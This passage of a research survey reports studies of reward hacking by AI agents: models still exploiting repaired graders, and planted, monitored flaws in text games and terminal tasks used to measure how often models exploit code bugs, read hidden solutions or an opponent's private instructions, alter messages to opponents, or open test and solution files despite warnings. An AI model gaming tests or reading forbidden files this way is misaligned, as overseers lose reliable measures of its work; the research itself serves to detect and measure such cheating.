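The procedure can stop after three failed attacks, which is weak evidence that no exploit remains. If the attacker finds an exploit in a third of its attempts, all three attempts will miss it with probability (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. If it finds the exploit once in a thousand attempts, the chance that all three miss is 99.7 percent. A model that tried the exploit at that lower rate during training would find it about 100 times in 100,000 attempts, and each success would make the model more likely to try it again.

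Stronger models still found exploits after the repairs. With the grader's code and three attempts per task, Opus 5 exploited 71.6 percent of the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks and 88.7 percent of the KernelBench tasks at least once. A model in training usually can't read the code, but unlike the attackers in these tests, it gets a reward after every attempt. Zeng and colleagues leave training a model on the repaired graders to future work, so the repairs' effect on learned behaviour is unknown.

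### Planting flaws to measure how often models use them

Measuring how often a model exploits flaws when told only to do the task requires recognizing each exploit reliably, so Roth and colleagues planted flaws that a program can monitor. They tested 12 models on 21 text games, including the puzzle games described earlier, in sessions of three games. On average, models exploited a bug in the game's code in 34.8 percent of sessions and read a hidden solution in 12.7 percent. In two-player games, they read the opponent's private instructions in 17.5 percent of sessions and altered the text sent to the opponent in 3.8 percent.

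A model's rate for one flaw poorly predicted its rate for another. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60 percent of sessions but the hidden solution in only 10 percent.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 terminal tasks. A script gives every task a folder with the reference solution and the tests, and a monitor records each time the agent reads or changes those files. Every task has the same planted flaw, so the experiment measures how often a model uses a shared exploit across many variants. The researchers ran five models on every task with five versions of the prompt, and the 2,225 runs cost about $2,500.

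Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5 percent of tasks. A designer who doesn't know about a flaw can give only a general warning against unintended solutions, which reduced the rate to 15.9 percent. An explicit ban on solution and test files reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7 to 59.8 percent with the general warning, and was still 16.3 percent when the prompt banned the folder by name.

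The monitor records access reliably, but access isn't always cheating. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so, and offered to redo the work without them. The access rates in runs without a warning therefore include some behaviour that a user might accept. They also leave out any exploit that doesn't involve the folder, which is why the researchers treat them as a lower bound on cheating.

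The choice of planted flaw greatly affects the result. The researchers ran four of the models on two other benchmarks for cheating. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and a model can pass only by cheating, all four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for coding agents, none cheated on more than 2 percent.

Designers could also plant flaws in a grader to measure how thorough a search is. If an attacking model found 15 of 20 planted flaws, the designers could expect it to miss about a quarter of the accidental ones too, provided both kinds were equally hard to find.
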